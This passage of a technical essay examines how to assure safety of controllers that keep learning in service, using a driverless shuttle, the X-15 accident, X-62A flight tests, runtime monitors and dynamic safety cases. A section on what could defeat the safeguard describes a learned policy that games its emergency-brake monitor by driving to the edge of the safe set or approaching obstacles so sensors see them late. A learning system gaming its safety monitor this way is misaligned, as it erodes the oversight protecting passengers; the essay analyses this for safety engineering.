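A learning shuttle also creates risks while it gathers experience. Reinforcement learning improves a policy partly through exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. Eder and colleagues point out that the learner has to perform both desirable and undesirable actions to tell them apart. A robot may therefore violate its safety requirements while it learns, which they consider intolerable when people work close to it.

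If the shuttle tried a random action in only one decision out of 10,000, it would do so an average of 3.6 times an hour. Most of these experiments would be harmless. Skipping the brakes for a tenth of a second at full speed uses 0.6 metres of the braking rule's 2-metre margin. But such a brief experiment teaches the learner very little, and more informative ones are often riskier. To find out whether braking later gives a better ride, the shuttle has to delay braking for longer, and four skipped decisions in a row would use 2.4 metres, which is more than the margin.

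Passengers are exposed to the system's exploratory actions as well as its learned policy, so tests of the learned policy alone would understate the risk. The operator could limit which actions the learner may try, or switch exploration off, but without exploration the learner gets no evidence about actions it doesn't already favour.

Learning about one situation can also damage what a policy has learned about another. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and a policy with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose that the distance at which the shuttle starts to brake, in metres, is

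$$d = a + b\,w,$$

where $w$ is 0 on a dry road and 1 on wet leaves. On a dry road the shuttle needs 9 metres to stop, and on wet leaves it needs 12. With a 2-metre margin the right distances are 11 and 14, so training has produced $a = 11$ and $b = 3$.

In spring the operator fits better brakes, which can slow the shuttle by 4.5 metres per second squared on a dry road. From full speed the shuttle still travels 3 metres before the brakes act, but it then stops within another 4. With the 2-metre margin, the right braking distance falls to 9 metres. The new brakes make no difference on wet leaves, because the tyres lose their grip first. The summer is dry, and as the shuttle learns from every trip, $a$ falls from 11 to 9. The weight $b$ stays at 3, because $w$ is 0 all summer and so $b$ gets no correction. When the leaves fall in autumn, the shuttle starts braking at $9 + 3 = 12$ metres instead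 of 14, which leaves no margin.

Every update that summer improved the shuttle's braking on the roads it was driving on. The mistake could not show up in the summer's data because they contained no wet leaves. A real network uses the same thousands of weights in different situations, so an update's side effects are harder to see than in this example. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings into each update, but they still have to check that this worked for the situations that matter. Bragg and Habli expected wrong decisions mostly early in operation, but a learner that forgets can become more dangerous after months of good service.

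The third problem arises because the policy partly determines its own data. Suppose the shuttle slows down well before a school entrance, and for months nobody there comes close to being hit. The recordings show that slowing down added travel time and that no collisions happened, so a learner that relies mainly on recent experience may start braking closer to the entrance. It then keeps moving the braking point closer until a near miss or a collision corrects it. In the earlier example, successful evenings similarly misled the nurses into thinking it was safe to borrow vials.

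People around the shuttle adapt as well. If pedestrians notice that it always stops for them, more of them may step out in front of it. The developers' pre-service estimate of how often that happens would then be out of date, partly because the shuttle stops so reliably.

### A hundred shuttles, a hundred policies

So far the fleet has shared one policy. If each shuttle learns separately, the 100 shuttles have 100 different policies after the first day and produce 36,500 in a year. Each policy drives for only 10 hours before the next update. Ten hours without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per hour, or one failure every three hours and twenty minutes. If one shuttle stopped learning, it would need about 820 years to drive 3 million hours.

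Separate learning also makes faults harder to deal with. When one shuttle brakes too late at a junction, the operator doesn't know whether the others would do the same. To recall every shuttle with the fault, the operator has to find out which ones have it. Pooling the learning avoids this and gives each policy 100 times as many hours, but it also means that a bad update reaches every shuttle on the same morning.

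Configuration control requires knowing exactly which version of each component is in each vehicle, and which evidence belongs to that version. When a shuttle keeps learning, tracking the versions is laborious but possible, since a computer can store the policy's weights after every update, along with the experience that produced them. Linking evidence to each version is harder, because most of the stored policies have hardly any evidence of their own.

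An update can also invalidate evidence about components that nobody has changed. Suppose the engineers tested the shuttle's conventional steering for a certain bend at up to 3 metres per second, because the learned controller always slowed to that speed. After an update, the controller takes the bend at 4 metres per second. The steering software is the same, but its tests don't cover the new speed.

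*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers write down such assumptions at each boundary between learned and conventional components. The specifications would have version numbers and change along with the model, its training data, the conditions of use and the evidence from service. If the shuttle's specification included a limit of 3 metres per second, a program could at least detect that the new policy breaks it. The proposal is sensible, but it is part of a research agenda, and it would still miss any assumption that nobody thought to write down.

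### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller has already contributed to a fatal accident. On 15 November 1967 the experimental rocket plane X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

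The system, called the MH-96, used a rule written by its designers to adjust its gains, the numbers that set how strongly the control surfaces respond to an unwanted rotation. It had no reward and didn't explore, so it did not use reinforcement learning.

The X-15 needed a high gain in thin air, where control surfaces have little effect and have to move a lot, but the same gain could make the aircraft swing back and forth in denser air. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the MH-96 controller monitored its own output for oscillations at around half a cycle per second, a sign of approaching instability. It lowered the gain when the oscillations exceeded a fixed threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain about as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as its two sister aircraft, which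 lacked the system, and the difference was most noticeable during re-entry.

The accident happened on the aircraft's 65th flight. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr start their reconstruction with a cause unrelated to adaptation. One minute after launch, the motor of a scientific experiment in the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required anyone to test the equipment under flight conditions before installing it.

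Malfunction lights came on, and the aircraft slowly drifted to the right. Adams had switched the main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and later seems to have responded to it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground controllers had signs of trouble but kept telling him he was looking "real good". About four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

Adams came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

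Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he took direct control with the left-hand stick, but he apparently forgot. If he had disengaged it, the oscillation would probably not have happened. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

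The adaptive system was the last link in the chain of events that led to the crash, so "adaptive control caused the crash" is an incomplete summary. A photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "non-robust adaptive controller", and Rushby's slides also attribute it to adaptive control. Neither the caption nor the slides mention the experiment in the wingtip, the display or the ground controllers.

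Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role in the accident. They simulated the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off course, dived and spun much like the real one, but did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or Adams's recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. They conclude that with such a controller all of the program's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. A simulation of one assumed failure can't support that conclusion, particularly because it left out the pilot's misreading of the display. It does show that controllers described as "adaptive" can have very different evidence behind them.

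The accident is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, but it illustrates two points that apply to any controller that changes in flight. First, sixty-four earlier flights had not produced this combination of failures. Second, according to Barshi and colleagues, the adjustment that made the aircraft easier to fly could also let a fault in the control system interfere with the pilot's control.

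### Adaptations that leave the safety case intact

Some systems can adapt without weakening their safety case. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) classifies adaptations by their effect on the system's safety and its safety case. Its example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller so that the water reaches a higher temperature setting within 60 seconds of the change. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

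| Type | What the heater does | Why it should stay safe | Safety case in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | adjusts its controller, while a separate monitor can cut the power and close a valve | the adjustments can't affect the monitor | stays the same |
| I | chooses among 10 controller settings | engineers have shown that each is safe in all permitted conditions | stays the same |
| II | chooses among 10 settings that are each safe only for certain water flows and temperatures | the heater checks that the conditions for its setting hold | changes with each new setting |
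| III | changes the weights and structure of a neural network | the heater tests each new network in simulation before using it | changes with each new network |

Type I avoids the problem of the unknown successor because engineers have checked every setting in advance, as with the switching controllers that Wilkinson and colleagues exempted. The shuttle could adapt in this way if its developers froze three braking policies, tested each over the entire route in all permitted weather, and let it learn which one passengers find most comfortable.

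Diemert and Weber conclude that the type depends on what the learner is allowed to change, not just on whether the system learns. This usefully corrects the idea that any learning in service undermines a system's safety case. However, they go slightly too far when they write that a learner choosing among safe settings cannot affect safety. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself, and the learner decides when to switch. Diemert and Weber do require the safety case to show that changing settings is safe, but for a learner, that has to include the whole sequence of changes.

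In Type II, the heater starts with a cautious setting that suits almost any water supply. If it is installed where the water is very cold and fast-flowing, it measures the supply for an extended period. Once the measurements show with high confidence that the water is consistently below 2 °C, the heater switches to a more aggressive setting that is safe only for such water, and records the new condition in its safety case. Type II adaptations may only tighten the conditions. Taken literally, that rule would stop the heater from using another Type II adaptation to return to the cautious setting when the water warms up in summer, so the safety case also has to explain how the system would handle a broken condition safely.

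The MH-96 resembles a Type II system without that protection. Its designers set the rule for its gains in advance, but a high gain was safe only in some conditions. When those conditions ended, safety depended on the MH-96 lowering the gain in time or the pilot switching the system off.

A shuttle that updates its network after every trip belongs to Type III. Nobody can list all the networks it might arrive at, so the shuttle has to test each candidate itself. Diemert and Weber's heater installs a new network only if the network passes a suite of simulated scenarios that probe for dangerous behaviour. The safety case then needs an argument that this automatic test is good enough despite its limits. Any mistake in the simulator, such as the wrong braking strength on wet leaves, would affect the shuttle's approval of every new network.

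After each change, the heater also monitors warning signs, such as the time the outgoing water spends within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If that time exceeds a threshold, for example 60 seconds in the past hour, the heater resets its controller. This is a sound precaution, and engineers can also use such measurements to update their confidence in a safety case. But the monitoring restarts whenever the heater installs a new network. If it installed one every night, no network would be monitored for more than a day, and the problem of short failure-free records would return.

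Diemert and Weber have tried their classification only on this imaginary heater, and they say this is not enough to show that it works for other systems. They also admit that the heater is an odd candidate for anything above Type 0. On a real heater, they would probably fit an independent monitor that cuts the power when the water gets too hot, and let the rest of the controller adapt without restriction.

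## Can a verified safeguard contain an unverified learner?

The independent monitor that could protect Diemert and Weber's water heater is a simple example of runtime assurance, in which a verified monitor overrides an unverified controller before it can cause harm. The learner proposes each action, and the monitor measures the system's state, such as the water temperature. A switching rule determines when a verified fallback takes over from the learner, which on the heater means cutting the power.

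Only the monitor, the rule and the fallback need rigorous evidence, and they can be simple and stay the same for years. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) concludes that it doesn't really matter whether the learner keeps learning, because the safety argument treats it as a black box. If this is right, an assessor no longer needs to know how the learner's policy will change.

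### When does the monitor have to act?

Suppose the operator buys a faster shuttle, fitted with seat belts, for a main road. It travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The learner still makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate the shuttle at up to 2 metres per second squared. The fallback is an emergency brake, which its engineers say always slows the shuttle at 5 metres per second squared or more.

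A switching rule that simulates the next second and brakes if the shuttle would hit something can brake too late. At a steady 20 metres per second, the simulation predicts a collision only when the obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, but the shuttle needs 40 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) points out that look-ahead rules like this are popular but do not guarantee safety. Inertia may have made the accident unavoidable by the time the fallback takes over.

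A sound rule asks whether the fallback could still succeed. If $g$ is the gap to a stationary obstacle, $v$ the shuttle's speed and $b$ the assured braking, the fallback can succeed from any state in which

$$g \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

These states form the recoverable set. Once the shuttle is in the set, full braking keeps it there, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Control theorists call such a set invariant.

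The monitor has to act slightly before the shuttle reaches the edge of the set, because the learner might spend the next 0.1 seconds accelerating:

1. In that time the shuttle covers $20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 2.01$ metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second.
2. Braking from that speed takes $20.2^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40.80$ metres.
3. The monitor must therefore intervene about 42.8 metres from the obstacle.

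(This assumes that the brakes act at once. A delay of half a second would add about 10 metres.)

This calculation uses none of the learner's weights, so the shuttle would stop in time even if the learner had changed overnight or were choosing actions at random.

The physical model does appear in it. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, the same rule can leave the shuttle 40.80 metres from the obstacle at 20.2 metres per second. It then hits the obstacle at

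$$\sqrt{20.2^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 40.80} \approx 9 \text{ metres per second}.$$

So the guarantee holds however much the system learns, but only if the braking figure is right. A reviewer can at least find the 5 and question it, as with the hand-written 11-metre rule. If the engineers change it to 4, the monitor has to intervene at 53 metres, even on dry roads where it doesn't need to intervene that early.

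### Switching, blocking and adjusting

The 42.8-metre rule is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which the fallback takes over completely when the state nears the edge of the recoverable set. Simplex is easy to analyse but cautious. At 42 metres, the monitor would override a learner that was already braking hard. Miller and colleagues confirm that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can prevent harmless use of the learner. To allow more of that use, they train the switching rule by reinforcement learning. Their proof covers the rule that earns the highest possible reward in a model of the system, so an assessor would need evidence that training had found that rule.

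Shielding suits a learner that picks from a list of actions. For each state, engineers work out in advance which actions lead to another state from which safety can still be guaranteed, and the shield blocks the rest. For example, the shuttle might be 42.5 metres from an obstacle and able only to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, hold its speed or brake at 5. Accelerating would leave a gap of 40.5 metres at a speed that needs 40.8 metres to stop, so the shield blocks it. Holding speed would leave the same gap but need only 40 metres, so the shield allows it. Computing a shield requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computing power.

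A safety filter alters the learner's action as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the shuttle, a natural choice is the gap that would be left after an emergency stop:

$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The filter permits only actions that satisfy the control barrier condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

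where $dh/dt$ is the rate at which $h$ changes with time $t$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and 20 metres to spare, $h$ may fall by at most 10 metres per second. The smaller $h$ gets, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A shuttle that starts with $h$ above zero therefore never leaves the safe set.

The gap shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed changes at the rate $a$, the acceleration, so $dh/dt = -v - va/b$. Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

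$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 metres per second, with $b = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the limits are:

| Gap (metres) | Left after an emergency stop, $h$ (metres) | Highest permitted acceleration (metres per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 2.5, more than the learner can ask for |
| 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |

If the learner's action is below the limit, the filter lets it through; otherwise, it substitutes the limit. The braking builds up gradually instead of being applied all at once at 42.8 metres, and a larger $\alpha$ would make it start later. The condition treats time as continuous, so a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds needs a small extra margin here too.

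Formulas for $h$ are hard to find for complicated systems. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, avoid the need for one by computing an escape plan at every step. In the simplest version, which assumes a perfect model, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\; x_i \in X,\; u_i \in U,\; x_N \in X_f.$$

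Here $u_L$ is the action the learner proposes, $u_0$ is the action the system will take, and $u_1$ to $u_{N-1}$ are the rest of the plan. The model $f$ predicts each state $x_i$. The set $X$ contains the permitted states, $U$ the actions the machinery can deliver, and $X_f$ the states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the shuttle, $X_f$ could be the states in which it is standing still. The filter leaves the learner's action unchanged if a safe plan can begin with it. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it can continue with the previous one.

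This works while the policy is still learning, so it addresses the danger of exploration. The shuttle could try braking later, but only if it could still stop.

The full method allows for noise and for errors in the model, and it guarantees safety with a chosen probability at each time step. At ten steps a second, a probability of 99.9% per step allows an average of 36 violations an hour. The method also assumes a bound on the model's error, which engineers estimate from data. Wabersich and colleagues suggest improving the model as more data arrive, so that the learner can explore more. But if that happens in service, the safeguard is learning too, and earlier evidence about it may no longer apply.

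### Flight tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test experimental flight controls. Its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The system is essentially Simplex with a human safety pilot as the last resort. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives the safety pilot control.

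In 2022, engineers installed computers for machine learning but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that every flight test had therefore been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

AI agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights that December. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the safety trips for the speed of the work. The team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems.

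The programme then staged mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Engineers updated the control laws overnight and flew them the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes how the engineers learned to load agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off.

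In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes three stages of testing: simulation, tests with real aircraft hardware, and supervised flight. The criteria for stopping an engagement included descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Between flights, engineers corrected problems the pilots had complained about, such as closing in too fast for a gunshot. Presumably they did not have to assure the safety trips again each time, because those had not changed. But none of these accounts describes the formal approval step, so it is unclear how closely anyone examined the overnight changes.

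The X-62A is good evidence that a fixed safeguard can make rapid changes of policy manageable, but weaker evidence about learning in service, because each flight tested a reissued policy. Engineers fed flight data back into the simulator, where the AI learned more (Fortune, 2024). According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, which reflects well on the agents but means that the dogfights did not test the human fallback. Approval for a test flight is also not certification, and the head of the Test Pilot School, Colonel James Valpiani, said that no route existed to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024).

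In September 2024 the same aircraft carried a filter based on control barrier functions. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The filter continually calculated whether the aircraft could still make that turn without breaking a limit, and mixed the two sets of commands accordingly:

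$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{turn}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. However, the measured g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The wet road causes the same kind of error on the shuttle, with worse results.

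A hostile pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved learner, though a learner can try far more approaches than one person can in five flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already applied such a filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

Tests have since moved to more ordinary aircraft. In July 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 with unmodified core software. A pilot on board could take control by flipping a switch. The Air Force's planned combat drones have no pilot on board. Instead, their architecture separates the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely from the mission software, so that developers can update the mission software often, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril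 CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

### Satellites and lookup tables

Spacecraft engineers are combining this kind of safeguard with a second kind of monitor. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) uses "guardrails" for safeguards that intervene and "watchdogs" for programs that predict when a neural network is about to perform badly. A guardrail can prevent a violation that someone has defined, while a watchdog can only warn but may do so earlier.

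In their example, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chose where a small satellite pointed a sensor. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. During a test in orbit, the satellite turned away as the Sun approached the target, and after about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target. When the team ran the watchdog on the flight data, the watchdog's predictions began to worsen at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. This is encouraging, but it covers only one event, which resembled the simulations used to build the watchdog.

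Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrails' performance to a later paper. The policy was trained on the ground and did not learn in orbit. They expect any future onboard training to rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, and say that verifying such training will require further techniques.

Safety nets are a different approach, possible when engineers already know the right answer for every input. The ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems, which includes ACAS Xu, uses tables of advice too large for current aircraft computers, and the networks that imitate them get some entries wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied simplified open-source versions of these systems. They compared the network with the table at every entry and stored the correct advice for the entries it got wrong in a smaller table. The system checks the smaller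 table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

With the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries and the small table corrected the rest, so the combination gave the right advice at every grid point of the original table. For horizontal manoeuvres, it was also almost a thousand times smaller than that table. The guarantee covers only the grid points, not the distances and angles between them. An earlier study had checked whole regions, but for a narrower set of encounters.

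A safety net is built for one particular network. If the network's weights change, its mistakes change too, and engineers have to repeat the whole comparison. The shuttle's developers could not build a safety net, because they have no table of correct accelerations to compare the policy with. A monitor for the shuttle has to work without knowing the best action, and only needs to recognise when the fallback is about to run out of room.

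### What could defeat the safeguard?

Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to add a learner to an existing system. In one, the learner can take over ordinary control while an existing independent safety function, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, stays unchanged. If the learner behaves badly, it will cause unnecessary shutdowns, which they treat as a problem of reliability, not safety.

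In other systems, the ordinary control software prevents accidents. That software can become the fallback, but the safety case then has to show three things, each of which can fail: that the monitor will hand over control in time, that the control software can avoid an unsafe state from that point, and that neither the learner nor the monitor can interfere with the control software.

The monitor must measure the distance to a hazard to hand over in time, but sensors can't measure the distance to a child hidden behind a parked van. The engineers could assume that every van hides a child who might step out 2 metres ahead of the shuttle. But to stop within 2 metres, even with assured braking of 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle would have to pass every parked van at no more than about 4 metres per second. That would be safe but would make the faster shuttle pointless on any street with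 parked cars.

Sensors can also be wrong. If the sensor overestimates the gap by 5 metres, the monitor intervenes 5 metres too late and the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Engineers can add a margin for an error whose size they can bound, but no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether. If the learner uses the same sensor, both will miss it. The X-62A flights provide limited evidence on this point, since Valpiani told Aerospace America that all earlier research on AI in air combat had involved some kind of simulated stand-in. (In April 2026 an agent on the X-62A did intercept an aircraft using live infrared data, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.)

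A safeguard can even contribute to an accident, as the A320's logic did at Warsaw when it kept the spoilers shut on the runway.

Some systems have no safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a shuttle but not on a level crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A safe fallback is even harder to find for a policy that recommends drug doses for sepsis, because both withholding a drug and continuing it can kill the patient. Test programmes often use a person as the fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a flight test, assumes daylight, scenarios planned in advance, and a safety pilot who can take control at any time. A driverless shuttle has nobody on board to take over.

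Even a good fallback fails occasionally, so it matters how often the system needs it. If the monitor intervenes $D$ times an hour, and the fallback fails with probability $q$ each time, then

$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = D \times q.$$

If the emergency brake fails once in 10,000 uses, the shuttle must use it less than once every 100 hours to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. How often the shuttle uses it depends on the learner. Winther and Fredriksen's "reliability problem" therefore becomes a safety problem if the overrides are frequent enough, and a black-box argument can't show that they will stay rare.

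Learning may make them more frequent. During training, the emergency brake is part of the learner's environment. If the reward favours speed and doesn't penalise overrides, the best policy is to drive at full speed until the monitor intervenes. At 20 obstacles or red lights an hour, the brake would then fail dangerously about once every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the limit. A shuttle that routinely operates at the edge of the safe set also has no margin for errors in the model, such as a wrong figure for wet roads.

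Deducting reward for each override would probably help, but a policy can also avoid overrides by approaching obstacles in ways that make the sensor detect them late, for example around a tight bend. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because learning favours whatever scores well. The safeguard also has to stay switched on, as Miller and colleagues note for shields. A policy trained behind a safeguard may never have learned to brake on its own.

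### Has the monitor rescued Safety-I?

The safeguard can largely contain the learned policy when the shuttle's sensors can detect the obstacle. It restores a readable link between the hazard and the test, which the assessor had lost with the learned policy. That link depends on the 42.8 metres, and engineers can check it before the first passenger boards. Bragg and Habli's claim that constraints fixed at design cannot assure safety throughout a system's life is wrong for this hazard, provided the brakes and sensors perform as assumed and overrides stay rare. Hollnagel's description of Safety-I also fits well, since a monitor either works or has failed.

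The opposite reading is based on what the safety case leaves out. Suppose the shuttle's first policy slows down near bus stops, where people sometimes step into the road, and a later policy does not. No obstacle is in the way in either case, so the monitor does not intervene. The safety case would stay the same even though people at the bus stop would be in more danger. It would also stay the same if the learner became better at anticipating pedestrians. The safety case therefore omits the learner's everyday adjustments, which a supporter of Safety-II would most want to understand.

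Winther and Fredriksen accept part of this. They write that a monitor that checks the learner's output also limits how clever the system can be, because it will reject a good action that it can't recognise as safe. They answer that people usually want AI for reasons other than safety, such as a smoother ride, and that simple rules with radar or lidar can prevent collisions. That answer is good for adaptive cruise control, their own example, but less convincing for a driverless shuttle among pedestrians, where avoiding a collision often depends on slowing down before there is anything to detect.

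So a safety case for the shuttle needs an estimate of how much of the total risk the monitor can control. Suppose that, without any safeguard, 80% of serious collisions would involve an obstacle visible early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. A perfect monitor would then prevent that 80%. The other 20% would still depend on the learner, and for these collisions the developers have only the evidence available for any learned policy, such as large-scale testing or statistical certification. If the policy changes every night, they can't rely on yesterday's tests for that 20%.

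## Can a safety case be kept up to date while the system runs?

If a shuttle's policy changes every night, its safety case keeps needing new evidence after the shuttle enters service. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, 2015) proposes a way to use that evidence. In a dynamic safety case, engineers or programs use operational data to update the reasoning and the confidence in it.

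Bragg and Habli, who built on the idea three years later, list its three principles. Engineers should compute their confidence in the safety of ongoing operations, and update the reasoning behind it, without waiting for an accident. They should make the safety case more formal so that software can find every claim that depends on a given measurement. They should also divide the work between programs and people.

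Under the stricter conventional view, as Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise it in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, engineers should not update an argument often, and an argument that needs updating once the system is operating was invalid to begin with. Few safety cases would meet that standard for long. Habli notes in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* that the things a safety argument typically depends on, including the design, the environment, the list of hazards and the estimates of risk, can all change and often do.

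### From operating data to a revised argument

Habli describes a four-step loop. An example of how it would work is the faster shuttle, whose safety case assumes that its emergency brake always achieves a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

1. **Identify.** Engineers look for sources of uncertainty in the safety case and link each one to something they can measure. Here the uncertainty is whether the brakes are as strong as assumed, and the measurement is the deceleration in every hard stop.
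2. **Monitor.** The shuttles record that measurement in service.
3. **Analyse.** A program compares the results with a threshold and recalculates the confidence in every claim that depends on them.
4. **Respond.** Engineers or programs change the shuttle, the safety case or both.

Engineers write rules for the last step in advance. In Habli's examples, a program deletes part of the argument if traffic becomes denser than that part assumes. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the program creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

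Neither rule protects anyone by itself. If the shuttles measure braking of only 4 metres per second squared, deleting the claim about the brakes corrects the safety case, but the passengers are safer only once the monitor intervenes at 53 metres instead of 42.8.

### Certification just in time

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) suggested moving part of certification to runtime eight years before dynamic safety cases. Rushby started with ordinary software whose final configuration is set late. The configuration data for an airliner's shared computers can reach 50,000 lines, and a mistake in it could affect many functions at once. If a program can check a configuration against the requirements at design time, it can do the same when the system loads, when it has to check only the configuration about to run.

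Rushby extended this to systems that adapt. At design time, analysts have to anticipate every state the system might reach, whereas a program at runtime needs to consider only the states reachable from the present one, perhaps only a short way ahead. But only automated calculations can move to runtime, so people still have to decide beforehand what the requirements are and whether the models are sound.

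Eder and colleagues considered the idea for robots that learn new tasks on the factory floor. A runtime check has to cover only the behaviour a robot has adopted, rather than the huge number it might learn.

For the shuttle, a program could try each night to prove that the new network brakes hard enough whenever an obstacle is within 11 metres. If it found a counterexample, the shuttle would keep the old policy. A successful proof would provide some evidence about the new policy before the first passengers board in the morning, which operating data cannot do. A similar check could catch a policy that could no longer brake properly on wet leaves, provided someone had specified the distance it needs there. It would miss a policy that no longer slows down near bus stops if nobody had made that a requirement.

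### Bragg and Habli's safety argument

Bragg and Habli's own safety argument has a conventional top claim, that the reinforcement learning system is acceptably safe. Its authors would first have to define the system, its environment and what counts as acceptable, and to whom. Beneath this they put four claims, about situations in which the system should always have at least minimum safety:

| Claim | What it means for the shuttle |
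|---|---|
| Safe configuration | The installed policy is safe |
| Safe reconfiguration | An update to the policy introduces no new hazardous behaviour |
| Safe transition | If no safe update is possible, the shuttle can get safely to its fail-safe state |
| Fail-safe state | The shuttle is safe there, with limited functions, for example parked |

Bragg and Habli propose only the structure and leave the evidence to later work. Engineers could supply the same kinds of evidence for the installed policy as for a frozen one, and Bragg and Habli would add runtime checks.

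Safe reconfiguration is much harder to show, and their wording is too weak because it only rules out new hazards. A shuttle that starts braking later near bus stops makes an existing hazard more likely without introducing a new one. The claim would have to limit the total risk after an update, which brings back the problem of showing that the new policy is no worse than the one it replaces.

The transition needs its own analysis because stopping can be dangerous. In Bragg and Habli's example, a car might delay handing control to a human driver until its speed and the conditions are within certain limits. A shuttle on a level crossing would have to clear the tracks before it parked. If the learned policy keeps driving in the meantime, the passengers depend on a policy that the system has just judged unsafe, so a verified fallback would be a better choice.

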